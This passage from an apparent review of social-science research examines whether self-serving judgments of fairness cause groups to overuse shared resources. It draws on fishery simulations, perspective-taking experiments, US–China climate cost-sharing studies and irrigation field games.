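After half an hour of discussion, each student in the simulated fishery privately chose a harvest. The unequal groups took 3,436 tons on average, 37% more than the sustainable total of 2,500. The equal groups took 2,614 tons, about 5% more. The unequal groups had also scored higher on egocentrism. Wade-Benzoni and colleagues offered self-favouring ideas of fairness as one explanation for the overfishing, along with people's expectations of what others would take.

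In a 2002 review of commons dilemma research, Kopelman and colleagues described the result more cautiously, as a positive correlation between overharvesting and egocentrism. Such a correlation can arise in several ways, and the harvests by role only partly fit the fairness explanation.

### Who took the fish, and who was biased

| Role in the unequal groups | Average harvest (tons) | Percentage of the sustainable total | Did egocentrism predict harvest within the role? |
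|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial | 1,622 | 65% | No |
| Small commercial | 1,200 | 48% | Yes |
| Competitions | 474 | 19% | Yes |
| Tours | 188 | 8% | Yes |

The role averages add up to 3,484 tons, slightly more than the group average, but the difference is too small to matter here. The two commercial fleets together took 2,822 tons, so the stock would have shrunk even if both recreational associations had stopped fishing. Any explanation of the overuse must therefore account for the commercial fleets' harvests. The large fleet was not solely to blame, since the other three took 1,862 tons, leaving only 638 tons that it could take without shrinking the stock.

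Wade-Benzoni and colleagues used regression, which estimates how much one quantity rises with another while holding other measured factors fixed. When they pooled the participants, those with higher individual egocentrism took more fish. But pooling can exaggerate this link because the roles differed in other ways. The tours representatives showed almost no bias on average and took the least, though they may have taken little simply because their business was small. Unless the analysis allows for role, that difference counts as evidence that bias increases harvests.

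Comparisons within a role avoid this problem, and in three of the four roles the more egocentric students did take more. So there were real differences among the tours representatives even though their average was near zero, with some claiming more than the others would grant them and some claiming less.

Egocentrism did not predict harvest among the large commercial representatives, who took the most. This fits the theory poorly, but it does not show that bias had no effect on them. Only 31 people had that role, and a sample of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about six times in ten. Regression also detects only whether people who differ in bias differ in harvest. If every large commercial representative had inflated their fair share by 200 tons and caught 200 tons more as a result, bias would have raised the harvest without predicting who took the most.

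Some of these representatives gave a simpler explanation in the debriefing, saying they had thought it fair to hold back but had taken more anyway. Remarks made afterward are weak evidence of how common a motive was, but people seldom accuse themselves of unfairness without reason. Whether they acted from greed or distrust, these students did not overfish out of a mistaken belief that a large catch was fair.

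In *When Do Fair Beliefs Influence Bargaining Behavior*, Buchan, Croson and Johnson studied buyers and sellers in Japan and the United States using a repeated ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People's beliefs about fairness predicted how they bargained when those beliefs matched their own interests. Similarly, a large commercial representative who thinks restraint is fair, even though it conflicts with profit, may be more likely to ignore that belief than a representative whose idea of fairness permits a bigger catch.

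### What the groups expected

When Wade-Benzoni and colleagues compared whole groups rather than individuals, egocentrism did not predict the total harvest. Groups did harvest more when their members expected others to take more.

That looks like distrust, but people's expectations of others' harvests can also predict the total without causing it. Suppose that in the meeting, the large commercial representative refuses to accept any cut. The other three will correctly forecast a big catch, and their forecasts will correlate with the group's total even if none of them changes their plans. People who have already decided to take a lot may also assume that others will do the same, or say so to excuse themselves.

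Egocentric judgments of fairness might cause overharvesting by creating distrust. A representative who hears three others make claims that sound greedy could conclude that they won't keep to any compromise, and then fish defensively. Egocentrism would then be the original cause, but it would seem to matter little in a regression that controlled for expectations about the others. The experiment cannot distinguish this process from ordinary distrust, because it did not change people's fairness judgments independently of their expectations.

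### How much overuse the claims could account for

By a rough calculation, self-favouring fairness could explain 275 of the 936 tons that the unequal groups overharvested. Their egocentrism score after discussion was 1.11. If everyone had accepted 2,500 tons as the limit and taken exactly the fraction they called fair, these groups would have taken 1.11 × 2,500 = 2,775 tons, which is 275 tons too many.

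| | Unequal groups | Equal groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harvest (tons) | 3,436 | 2,614 | 822 |
| Excess over 2,500 tons | 936 | 114 | 822 |
| Group egocentrism after discussion | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Excess implied by the claims (tons) | 275 | 75 | 200 |
| Implied excess as a percentage of actual excess | 29% | 66% | 24% |

On these assumptions, conflicting claims account for about 29% of the overuse in the unequal groups and about a quarter of the difference in overuse between unequal and equal groups. They could account for most of the small amount of overuse in the equal groups.

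The scores from before the discussion give a higher estimate. At a score of 1.23, the unequal groups would have taken 3,075 tons, which accounts for 61% of their excess. This could be the better estimate if students softened their stated views after the meeting but returned to their original ones when choosing a harvest, though there is no particular reason to think they did.

A more serious weakness is that the score does not measure how large a total harvest people thought fair. Suppose everyone in an unequal group thought a total harvest of 3,000 tons was fair. With the same score of 1.11, their claims would add up to 3,330 tons and account for 89% of the excess. A fair total of about 3,100 tons would account for all of it. The 29% limit therefore applies only if people accepted that the group should take no more than 2,500 tons.

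Some students may have doubted the scientific advice or thought that the fishing industry deserved a few years to adjust. Unequal groups may also have found it easier to give everyone a generous quota than to tell one association to take the largest cut. Only the students' answers in tons would show whether they inflated the total.

If they did inflate it, they believed they were being fair when they overfished, but they did not overfish because each favoured their own side over the others. The remedy would also differ, because agreeing on a formula for dividing the fish would not help much if everyone applied it to 3,100 tons.

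The calculation could also overstate how much of the overharvesting came from egocentric bias. It assumes that people take what they call fair, but some large commercial representatives admitted taking more. Their reported bias may not have affected how much they caught, in which case even 275 tons would be too much to attribute to it.

### Other differences between the groups

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues ran the equal groups later than the unequal ones and did not randomly assign students to the two kinds of group, which weakens the comparison between them. Kopelman and colleagues explain that random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the thing they changed. Without it, the 822-ton gap could partly reflect a different class of students, or what they had been taught by that point in their course.

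Even with random assignment, the two kinds of group would have differed in more than their sense of fairness. If the profit formulas resembled those of the later version, the commercial fleets could do the most damage and had the least reason to avoid it. Selfish players who cared nothing about fairness would respond to those incentives too.

Inequality can also make people more competitive. Kopelman and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Elizabeth Mannix in which groups shared resources among the divisions of a company. In some groups every division earned the same percentage of profit, and in others the percentages differed. Members of the unequal groups were more likely to see the group as competitive and to pursue individual gains. They were also more likely to retaliate against those who left them out of a coalition, and they used resources less efficiently. If inequality made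 people in the fishery more competitive too, they would have harvested more and probably claimed larger fair shares.

Personality could also explain the correlation between egocentrism and harvest. Psychologists measure social motives by asking people to make a series of choices that divide points between themselves and someone else. Those who mainly maximise their own points, or their lead over the other person, consistently take more from shared resources than those who care about the joint result. A competitive student might both call a large catch fair and take one, even if the belief about fairness did not influence the harvest. By measuring social motives before the exercise, researchers could compare students with similar motives but different ideas of fairness.

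The students' final fairness judgments may also have resulted from their harvest decisions rather than causing them, because students gave both at the same time. Someone who has just decided to take 1,500 tons has an obvious reason to report a high fair share, either to look consistent or to feel better about the choice. Judgments from before the discussion are less open to this objection, though a student could already have been planning a large catch.

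The fishery was also a class exercise, with no boats or crews to support and no fish to lose, so a student who took a large catch may just have been playing a role. Kopelman and colleagues cite a 1999 comparison by Anderson and others, which found that laboratory and field studies generally agree on the direction and size of effects, but that finding is an average over many research topics. Kopelman and colleagues also report that groups who deal with each other repeatedly cooperate more than groups formed anew each time. Students who choose a harvest only once, with people they will not fish beside again, may therefore overfish more than real fleets would.

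### Ambiguity as permission to take more

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues answered the suggestion that their participants were simply greedy by arguing that when it is unclear what is fair, people can take more and still believe they are behaving fairly. Greed and egocentric fairness are then compatible explanations, since people want a larger catch out of self-interest and ambiguity removes the guilt that would have restrained them.

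The argument builds on Thompson and Loewenstein's view that people dislike unfairness as well as wanting money. Kopelman and colleagues trace the general idea to Messick and Sentis, who in 1985 described a "social utility function" in which people value both their own outcome and how it compares with other people's. A simple version for a fishery shows how the two motives could combine. Suppose that someone thinks *f* tons would be fair and takes *h*. Each extra ton earns them *b* dollars, but their discomfort grows as they go further past *f*, so that the next ton costs them *k*(*h* − *f*) dollars' worth of unease. They stop fishing when that unease equals the profit:

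*b* = *k*(*h* − *f*), which gives *h* = *f* + *b*/*k*.

If a ton earns $6 and *k* is $0.02, this person takes 300 tons more than they consider fair. With a fair share of 1,000 tons, they catch 1,300. If ambiguity allows them to believe 1,150 tons is fair, they catch 1,450. They knowingly take 300 tons too many in both cases, and their biased sense of fairness adds another 150 in the second.

On this account, bias could still have influenced the large commercial representatives who admitted taking more than was fair, because they might have taken less if they had thought a smaller share was fair. The model also offers a possible explanation for why egocentrism might not predict harvests in their role. People with a lot to gain, or little dislike of unfairness, have a large *b*/*k*. If *b*/*k* varies widely among representatives, it will obscure the effect of differences in *f*. For example,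 someone with almost no dislike of unfairness will fish at full capacity whatever they think is fair.

This makes the authors' explanation possible, but the 1996 data do not establish it. The harvests would have been the same if the students did not sincerely believe their claims and used ambiguity only as an excuse. Neuber's experiment supports the view that such claims are sincere, because his participants were deciding for strangers and had nothing to excuse.

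Research on uncertainty about the size of a shared resource, a different kind of ambiguity, suggests the opposite. People who don't know how large the resource is tend to overestimate it and request more. Kopelman and colleagues suggest that this may partly be a way to justify greed, since people who take too much can say they thought there was more. The review describes a study by Roch and Samuelson (1997), which found that uncertainty raised harvests among people with individualistic or competitive motives, while cooperative people took the same amount or less. If ambiguity mainly caused honest mistakes, it should have raised cooperative people's harvests too, although they may have noticed the uncertainty and chosen to be careful.

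The comparison is limited because uncertainty about the size of a fish stock differs from uncertainty about who deserves the fish. To test directly whether egocentric fairness causes overharvesting, researchers would have to vary how ambiguous fairness is while keeping capacities and profits the same. They might tell some groups of unequal users, chosen at random, that a neutral panel had judged one division fair, and leave the other groups to argue about fairness from the same figures. If the panel's judgment reduced both what people claimed as their fair share and what they harvested, without making them trust each other more, that would be good evidence that egocentric judgments of fairness cause overuse.

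Harvests do not necessarily fall when people claim a smaller share as fair. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, found that considering other people's thoughts led participants to call a smaller share fair for themselves but then to take more.

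## Discussion, culture and perspective taking in the fishery, 2002 to 2016

After 1996, some researchers used the fishery exercise and similar ones to change what people thought about before choosing a harvest, and others used them to compare people from different countries. The experiments by Epley and colleagues bear most directly on whether egocentric fairness causes overuse, because they reduced the share people claimed was fair and also recorded how much people took.

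### Cod and chocolate chips

*Be Mindwise*, an extract from Epley's 2014 book, describes an experiment that simulated the conflict over cod in the North Atlantic. In each session, four people represented different fishing groups. They knew how many fish it took to maintain the stock, how many each group could catch, and what other fishing they might turn to if the cod collapsed. After discussing a fair solution for 25 minutes, each person reported their group's harvest for the following year.

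People in the control condition chose how much to harvest. In the other condition, they first considered how much each of the other three group members, with their own interests and concerns, would think it fair to harvest, which psychologists call perspective taking. This increased distrust and selfishness, and the groups that did it depleted the simulated stock fastest.

*When we expect selfish behavior*, an article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes another experiment, in which participants divided high-quality chocolate chips for a cookie-baking contest. Some stated only how much it would be fair for them to take. Others first considered what would be fair for the other parties, then wrote down a fair amount for everyone. The second group called a smaller amount fair for themselves than the first group did, but took more chips.

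Those who claimed fewer chips as their fair share did not take fewer. In a series of experiments, Epley and colleagues found the same gap between what people called fair and what they took.

The wording of the question may account for some of the drop in claims. People who fill in a figure for every party, rather than only for themselves, can see when the shares add up to too much. They may then claim less without having changed their minds about what they deserve.

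In the 1996 study, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues had every student state a fair harvest for all four members, so the scores may understate how much people claim when they think only of themselves. Filling in the form may even have encouraged some students to take more, though the equal groups filled it in too and overharvested very little.

### Why people took more after claiming less

Epley and colleagues call the effect "reactive egoism". In a competitive setting, considering others' point of view leads people to expect selfishness from them and to respond by being more selfish themselves. Considering others' point of view also makes people notice that others have reasonable claims, so they reduce the share they claim is fair for themselves.

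An example with invented figures shows how both can happen at once. Suppose the four members of a group all accept a total of 2,500 tons. Each takes their own fair share, plus a fifth of whatever they expect the other three to take beyond their combined fair share.

| Average member (tons) | Without perspective taking | With perspective taking |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share for oneself | 700 | 650 |
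| Fair share for the other three together | 1,800 | 1,850 |
| Expected harvest of the other three | 2,600 | 3,150 |
| Expected excess | 800 | 1,300 |
| Own harvest | 860 | 910 |
| Total harvest of all four | 3,440 | 3,640 |

Group egocentrism falls from 1.12 to 1.04, but the total harvest rises by 200 tons. For each member, the smaller claim lowers the harvest by 50 tons and the gloomier forecast raises it by 100. If only the forecast had changed, each member would have taken 960 tons. So fairness judgments can restrain people even when perspective taking makes the overall result worse.

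The effect was weaker in cooperative contexts, which is the best evidence that expectations drive it. The question's wording alone would not easily explain why competition makes people take more. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, likewise argue that perspective taking can lead people to form cynical theories about how others will behave, especially when they are competing. The weaker effect means only that perspective taking does less harm in cooperative groups, not that it makes them take less.

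People can reach a gloomy forecast without thinking that others are greedy. Participants in the cod experiment were asked what the others would consider fair, and an accurate answer can be alarming. The four fleets have capacities of 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 tons. If each owner prefers the rule that favours them, the owner of the 1,000-ton fleet can work out that the other three will sincerely claim about 1,333, 833 and 500 tons. Those claims together exceed the sustainable total of 2,500 tons, even without the owner's own catch.

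Egocentric fairness would then cause the distrust, as it may have in 1996, so an experiment showing that distrust matters does not rule out egocentric fairness.

### Whether the gloomy forecasts were wrong

Epley thinks such forecasts are usually too pessimistic. He argues that fishers believe others are more selfish than they really are, and that thinking carefully about a mistaken belief only makes its consequences worse. He says real cod fishers likewise distrusted one another and overfished until the fishery collapsed, though he offers no measurements of what they believed.

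His evidence that perspective taking does not improve accuracy comes from other settings. In one experiment with 104 couples, people predicted their partner's answers to twenty questions about attitudes, such as whether they liked to pay cash. Some first wrote about a typical day in their partner's life and tried to put themselves in their partner's place. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 1.5 points for people who did not do this exercise. *Perspective Mistaking*, by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, reports 25 experiments and concludes that understanding someone accurately requires learning their perspective from them rather than imagining it.

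But in the 1996 fishery, anyone who expected the others to overfish would have been right, at least about the group as a whole, because the unequal groups took 37% more than the sustainable total. In the invented example, members who took the others' perspective were also right to expect overfishing, but they overestimated it. They expected the other three to take 3,150 tons, but the actual catch was 2,730. Both figures are far above the 1,850 tons that the members considered fair. Some of that overfishing also happens because members all expect it from one another.

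Epley's remedy is to ask people what they think instead of imagining it. Among the couples, people who first interviewed their partner about the questions made errors nearly half as large as those of people who guessed. This may not work as well for fishing fleets, because a fleet owner who plans a large catch has a strong reason to hide it, while a husband has little reason to lie about whether he likes paying cash. The participants in the cod experiment had also just spent 25 minutes talking to each other, and perspective taking still increased their harvests.

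### Other tests of perspective taking

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the cod experiment. The nearest tests use other tasks, and their results are mixed.

*Imagine-Self Perspective-Taking and Rational Self-Interested Behavior in a Simple Experimental Normal-Form Game* reports a single two-player game with 404 participants, about half of whom were told to imagine themselves in the other player's position. These instructions led to more of the outcomes that rational, self-interested players would reach. The article describes this as consistent with reactive egoism, but the support is weak because people may also reach such outcomes by working out more carefully what the other player will do, without becoming more selfish.

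*Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* found the opposite tendency in bargaining over who would join a coalition. People told to take others' perspectives approached more players and made them more generous offers, although this did not increase their own payoffs. The difference may come from how the tasks are structured. Negotiators who expect others to be selfish still have a reason to be generous because they need someone to accept their offer, whereas groups in the fishery cannot refuse each other's harvests.

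Reducing egocentrism can have costs even where it does not increase taking. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman returned to credit for joint work in a companion article, *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*. In one of four experiments, they surveyed people who had written academic articles with at least three authors. Some of the 197 who replied simply estimated their own share of the work, while the rest first thought about what each co-author had done.

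Across the experiments, participants claimed less credit when they considered other people's contributions. But those who had contributed a lot noticed how little some of the others had done, and were then less satisfied and less interested in working with the group again than those who had contributed little. This happened especially in cooperative groups, where reactive egoism is weaker, so cooperation does not remove every drawback of perspective taking.

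### What the split means for the 1996 result

A 1996 study found that people's expectations of others predicted how much their groups harvested, but no one had tested whether changing those expectations would change harvests. Epley and colleagues later changed what people thought about, and harvests rose, which strengthens the case that distrust causes overuse.

Perspective taking changed both what people claimed as fair and what they expected others to take, and the larger harvests show only that the change in expectations had the greater effect. The result is therefore consistent with egocentric fairness also causing overuse. To isolate the effect of fairness, an experiment would have to lower people's claims while keeping their expectations fixed, perhaps by telling everyone truthfully what the other three had already caught.

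A mediator who persuades every party to accept a smaller share as fair has not necessarily protected the fish, and how the mediator does this may matter more than how far the claims fall. The fall in egocentrism after discussion in the 1996 study is therefore not evidence that talking reduced harvests.

### Feeling acquainted with the group

Later research suggests that discussion may reduce egocentrism partly because people feel they get to know each other. *Biased Social Perceptions of Knowledge* (Lee, Moeller and colleagues, 2015) used the 1996 shark exercise with 92 business students in 23 groups and analysed the 85 who gave complete answers. The four associations' catches matched the capacities of the four fleets described earlier, and the associations also had to halve their total catch.

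After a 30-minute discussion, the students rated how much they knew about the other members' intelligence, sincerity, political views, goals and other personal qualities, and how much the others knew about them. Finally, they stated what they considered a fair harvest for each association.

On average, students claimed 26.9% of the total they considered fair. If the four roles were about equally represented among the 85 students, this corresponds to a group egocentrism score of about 1.08, close to the 1.11 that Wade-Benzoni and colleagues found after discussion. Lee and colleagues did not set out to replicate that score, but the similarity is some evidence that the bias is about the same size in a different set of students.

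Students who thought they and the group had learned a lot about each other claimed less than others in the same role. So did those who thought they knew more about the group than it knew about them. The correlations were −0.33 and −0.28, so each accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in claims.

The two results are easier to interpret when rewritten in terms of the original ratings. Let *A* be how much a student felt they knew about the others, and *P* how much they felt the others knew about them, both on a seven-point scale. Lee and colleagues used the average of the two ratings, (*A* + *P*)/2, and half of the difference between them, (*A* − *P*)/2. With claims measured in standard deviations, a standard unit for how widely answers vary, their estimates give

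claim = −0.27(*A* + *P*)/2 − 0.60(*A* − *P*)/2 + constant ≈ −0.44*A* + 0.17*P* + constant.

Knowing others is associated with smaller claims, and being known with slightly larger ones. This fits the view of Lee and colleagues that people want to learn about the strangers they deal with but worry that revealing too much about themselves will leave them open to exploitation. The separate weights are imprecise, however, because students who gave a high score on one rating usually did so on the other.

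Something other than feeling well informed may have made the students more modest. They gave the ratings and the claims after the same discussion. Generous students might be better listeners, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people who like each other from the start may communicate better and cooperate more.

The study reports no harvests either. Given the experiments by Epley and colleagues, we cannot assume that the students who claimed less also fished less. There is some reason to hope they did, because they felt they knew the people in front of them and were not following an instruction to imagine rivals' views, but only their harvests could show whether they did.

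### Japan and the United States

If disagreement about the rule causes overuse, groups whose members share a rule should overuse the resource less. In *Cognitions and behavior in asymmetric social dilemmas* (2002), Wade-Benzoni and colleagues compared Japanese and American groups in an asymmetric dilemma. The Japanese groups cooperated more, expected more cooperation from others, and were more likely to allocate the resource equally.

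The Japanese groups' preference for equal allocation may seem surprising, because the study describes Japan as hierarchical and the United States as egalitarian, so one might expect the Japanese groups to defer to the largest user. If equal allocation means equal amounts, the 2,000-ton fleet would have to give up two-thirds of its catch while the 500-ton fleet gave up nothing. But Japan is also more collectivist, meaning that people put more weight on the group's goals, and a rule that everyone can calculate may help a group avoid a quarrel.

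People's claims are compatible when they all use the same rule, whichever rule it is, so the results are consistent with the egocentric explanation of overuse. The results are equally consistent with an explanation based on trust, because the Japanese groups also expected more cooperation. A comparison of two countries also cannot separate the effect of collectivism from the effects of other differences between the participants.

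Communication changed the Americans' expectations of others more than it did the Japanese participants'. This may be because the Japanese groups expected more cooperation even without communication, so their expectations had less room to rise. Members of a group that already shares a rule also learn less from hearing each other explain what they think is fair.

### Smaller users facing a powerful one

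Kopelman and colleagues put people from different countries in the same group. Between 1999 and 2002, they ran the shark exercise with managers on executive MBA programmes in Germany, Hong Kong, Israel and the United States. Their 2016 analysis covers 181 managers who represented recreational associations, the weaker parties in the fishery. Each manager stated an intended harvest before meeting the group, talked for half an hour with a more powerful commercial representative from another country, and then chose a harvest in private.

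The managers cut their planned harvests by 15% on average after the discussion. This is direct evidence about catches, unlike the fall in egocentrism in 1996, but the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its plans without talking. The change also varied widely between managers, and some raised their planned harvests.

Because these were the smaller users, their restraint could save only a limited amount of fish. In the unequal groups of 1996, the two recreational associations together took 662 tons. Cutting that by 15% would save about 100 tons, but the groups had overharvested by 936 tons.

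The average cut varied little with the managers' own nationality, from 12% among the Americans to 18% among the Germans. But the Hong Kong managers' harvests depended on whom they faced.

| Nationality of the powerful representative | Change that managers of all nationalities expected in that person's harvest | Change in Hong Kong managers' own harvests |
|---|---|---|
| German | +10% | −40% |
| American | −3% | −26% |
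| Israeli | +18% | +16% |

Kopelman and colleagues predicted that Hong Kong managers would adapt most to the powerful party, because their culture emphasises both hierarchy and loyalty to the group. The evidence for this is fairly thin. The study included only 50 Hong Kong managers, divided among three kinds of counterpart, and the overall interaction between the two parties' cultures was barely statistically significant. The participants were also executive MBA students, who may not be typical of their countries.

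Distrust explains only part of the pattern. Managers expected both Israeli and German representatives to take more. Hong Kong managers who faced Israelis raised their own harvests, but those who faced Germans made the largest cuts of all.

Among all 181 managers, changes in what they expected from the powerful representative did not correlate with changes in their own harvests. Differences in what the studies measured may explain why this result seems to conflict with those of 1996 and 2006. Kopelman and colleagues looked at how expectations about one powerful party changed during a discussion, whereas the 1996 study compared groups by how much their members expected others to take. The zero correlation could also result from two opposite reactions cancelling out. Some small users who expect the large fleet to overfish may take what they can, while others may cut back to preserve the remaining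 stock.

Kopelman and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both cite a 2006 study that found power reduces perspective taking, or considering others' views. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records only one attempt to replicate the finding, and it failed. Even if the finding were sound, it would not explain why large commercial fleets take so much, because the people who considered others' views in the cod experiment took more.

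## Climate burdens, irrigation and national fishing quotas since 2010

Students in the fishery exercise argued for associations they had joined minutes earlier, whereas people in a dispute over climate change already have a side as citizens of countries that would have to pay. Villagers who depend on fishing, forestry or irrigation know more about sharing a resource than most business students do. Experiments with such citizens and villagers offer some evidence on whether the pattern holds outside the classroom fishery.

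### One burden, with and without country names

Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011), in *Behind the veil of ignorance*, asked students in the United States and China to divide a cost between a rich party that was growing slowly and a poorer one that was growing fast. The cost was 1% of the parties' combined income. Students moved a slider that showed how each division would change both parties' incomes over the coming decades, and stopped at the division they considered fairest.

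The main analysis covers 332 American citizens at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and 292 Chinese citizens at Renmin University in Beijing. Each student saw one of three versions of a cost-sharing problem, chosen at random. In the open version, the United States and China had to share the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. In one disguised version, "Country A" and "Country B" had to build a dam on a border river. In the other, two neighbouring farmers had to divert a stream. The incomes, growth rates and costs were the same in all three versions.

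| Version | Poorer party's fair share of the cost, according to Americans | According to Chinese students | Gap (percentage points) | Cost covered if each side pays what its own students call fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 41.7% | 26.3% | 15.4 | 84.6% |
| Country A and Country B | 33.9% | 33.6% | 0.3 | 99.7% |
| Farmer A and Farmer B | 37.9% | 34.8% | 3.1 | 96.9% |

The last column treats the Americans as the richer party and shows the equivalent of group egocentrism for a burden. Unlike fair-share claims on a fishery, which add up to too much, offers to pay add up to too little. American students thought their country should pay 58.3% of the climate bill and Chinese students thought theirs should pay 26.3%, which leaves about 15% unpaid.

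A gap like that does not by itself show bias, because Americans and Chinese might honestly hold different principles of fairness for reasons unconnected with who bears the burden. Researchers cannot assign nationality at random, but they can vary whether people know that their own nationality is at stake. If the two groups held different principles, they should also have disagreed about Country A and Country B, but they gave almost identical answers. The small gap over the farmers could easily be due to chance.

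Kriss and colleagues describe the disguise as a mild "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for judging an arrangement without knowing one's own place in it. Removing the disguise raised the Americans' average by 7.8 points and lowered the Chinese students' average by 7.2, so the midpoint between them hardly changed. The two groups were similarly biased.

The disguise removed the country names, but it also turned a climate problem into a flood problem. Students who read "United States" and "China" could draw on what they knew about past emissions, current emissions or who buys the goods that Chinese factories make. If both groups had known the same facts and weighed them the same way, this knowledge should have moved their answers in the same direction. But Americans and Chinese may have learned different facts from their schools and newspapers. Some of the gap would then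 come from one-sided information, which is closer to the selective memory that Thompson and Loewenstein found than to a biased choice of principle. The experiment rules out a general cultural difference in ideas of fairness more firmly than it rules out one-sided information.

As a rough check, another 31 Carnegie Mellon students who were not American citizens also saw the open version, and on average they assigned China 33.2% of the cost. That is close to what both nationalities answered when the countries were disguised, though the group is small and may have included Chinese citizens.

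Differences among the students also fit the idea of a national bias. With other characteristics held fixed, Americans who called themselves very patriotic assigned China about 13 points more of the cost than other Americans did, and Democrats assigned it about 10 points less. Chinese students assigned China about nine points less when the slider started at the end where China paid nothing. The starting point had no such effect on the Americans, or on Chinese students who saw a disguised version. People may make less effort to find reasons to change a starting answer that suits them.

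The students received a small fixed payment, and their answers could not change their country's climate policy. They had less reason to bargain than the wage negotiators or the fishery students, so their answers are better evidence of what they believed, although some may have wanted to sound loyal. Kriss and colleagues also told everyone to assume that the sacrifice had to be made. This avoids an ambiguity in the 1996 experiment, where a large catch might have reflected a high estimate of the total available rather than a biased view of how to divide it. However, the students did not have to cut any emissions, and the study does not show that self-favouring judgments affect what people or countries do.

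Kriss and colleagues also paired every American answer with every Chinese one and counted the pairs that could reach a deal without either side conceding more than it already thought fair. If the two nationalities had given the same spread of answers, half of the pairs would have met this test. About 27% did in the open version, compared with about 47% in the version with Country A and Country B. Real countries can agree on terms that neither thinks quite fair, so these figures measure how far apart the starting points are.

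Hiding people's positions may not remove self-interest. Schilizzi and Iftekhar (2015), in *Context and self-serving bias in equity choices*, had 90 participants choose among fairness rules for dividing money, in groups of ten whose members differed in wealth and number of dependants. Participants tended to favour rules that paid them well, and this tendency was weakest, but still present, when they did not know which position they held. Someone who could hold any position can still favour a rule out of self-interest because its average payoff is high. Everyone also made the known-position choices first, so some may have carried a preference over from them, although Schilizzi and Iftekhar think this effect was minimal.

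Johansson-Stenman and Konow (2010) similarly conclude in *Fair Air* that people with a stake in an environmental dispute tend to apply principles of fairness in their own favour, consciously or not, and that the views of impartial third parties converge much more.

### Irrigators at the top and bottom of a canal

Irrigation gives upstream farmers a natural advantage because water reaches them first. In *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* (Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues, 2012), 120 villagers from Colombia and Thailand and 40 students from Bogotá and Bangkok played an irrigation game in groups of five.

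Each round, every player received ten tokens and decided how many to put into maintaining the canal. The total determined how much water was available. Ten tokens or fewer produced none, 16 to 20 produced 20 units, 21 to 25 produced 40, and the maximum was 100. Player A then took as much water as they liked, B took from what was left, and so on down to E. A unit of water was worth the same as a token kept. The researchers assigned the positions at random, and players could not talk.

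If everyone were selfish and expected the others to be selfish too, nobody would invest, and the group would earn 50 tokens a round. With full cooperation, it would earn 104. Over the first ten rounds, the groups earned about 72 a round.

Players A and B took significantly more water than D and E, although players in all five positions invested similar amounts. On average, the player furthest downstream received less water than they had invested in tokens. Janssen and colleagues call the upstream players "stationary bandits" because they took more than an equal share but left enough to keep the others investing.

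Downstream players responded when A took a large share. The group invested an average of 22.6 tokens after rounds in which A took a fifth of the water or less, but only 17.7 after rounds in which A took half or more. If investment falls from 22 tokens to 17, the canal carries 20 units of water instead of 40. Player A would still get more by taking half of the reduced flow (10 units) than by taking a fifth of the fuller canal (8 units). Self-interest could therefore explain upstream behaviour even if every player A thought an equal share was fair.

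After round ten, each group voted on a new rule. Seven of the 32 groups chose a quota that entitled everyone to a fifth of the water, with occasional inspections. In these groups, investment averaged 26.9 tokens after A had kept to a fifth and 14.8 after A had taken half or more. This drop was more than twice as large as the drop without a quota, and it could reduce the water from 60 units to 5. Players seem to have punished a large take more severely once the group had settled what a fair share was. That fits Wade-Benzoni and colleagues' argument that ambiguity protects people who take too much, but A took half or more only ten times in these groups, and the groups had chosen their own rule.

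Most groups (22) chose to rotate the order so that each player went first twice in ten rounds. Whoever went first then took most of the water, and average earnings fell. Players who had been downstream did the same when their turn came. They may have been copying behavior they had earlier resented, or they may have thought it fair, since everyone got a turn at going first and large takes by each player in succession can add up to equal shares. The amounts taken are consistent with both explanations.

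The experiment did not collect fairness ratings, which could have helped decide between these accounts. Players instead answered survey questions about trust, and their answers fit poorly with the idea that distrust drives overuse. Upstream players who trusted their community more took a larger share of the water. Janssen and colleagues suggest that these players may have trusted the others not to retaliate.

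Villagers in position E showed more restraint than self-interest would predict. They left 27% of the water that reached them, even though nobody in the game could use it after them. Some said in interviews that there are always people further downstream, or that trees and birds might need the last drops. Students in the same position took everything. The villagers' idea of fairness apparently came partly from outside the game and did not favour them.

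### Two members who can take more

The irrigation game had no equal groups for comparison. Nockur and colleagues assigned 248 participants to equal or unequal groups at random; the 1996 experiment had not used random assignment. Each group of four started with a pool of 160 units worth one euro cent each. Whatever remained after a round doubled, up to 160 units, so a group could take half the pool every round, or 12.5% per member, without shrinking it.

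In equal groups, each member could take up to 25% of the pool. In unequal groups, two advantaged members could each take up to a third, and two disadvantaged members up to a sixth each. Every group played six rounds under each of three systems. Under one, members decided alone how much to take. Under another, everyone received the median of the four proposed amounts. Under the third, members voted on complete divisions and decided alone if no division won three votes. The averages below cover only the first five rounds because many groups emptied the pool in the last.

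Across the three systems, members of unequal groups each took 14.2% of the pool and members of equal groups took 13.2%. Unequal groups therefore took about 57% in total and equal groups about 53%, while the sustainable limit was 50%. Nockur and colleagues can attribute this difference to inequality itself, but it is much smaller than the difference in 1996, when unequal groups exceeded the limit by 37% and equal groups by 5%.

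The overuse came mainly from advantaged members who were deciding alone. Their harvests can be set beside two of the division rules.

| Member of an unequal group | Most they could take | Equal-shares rule | Proportional rule | Average taken when deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged (two per group) | 33.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 17.4% |
| Disadvantaged (two per group) | 16.7% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.9% |
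| Whole group | 100% | 50% | 50% | 60.7% |

Advantaged members took about what the proportional rule would give them, and disadvantaged members took about what equal shares would give them, as egocentric fairness predicts. If each side had followed the rule that suited it better, the group would have taken 58.3% of the pool, close to the actual 60.7%.

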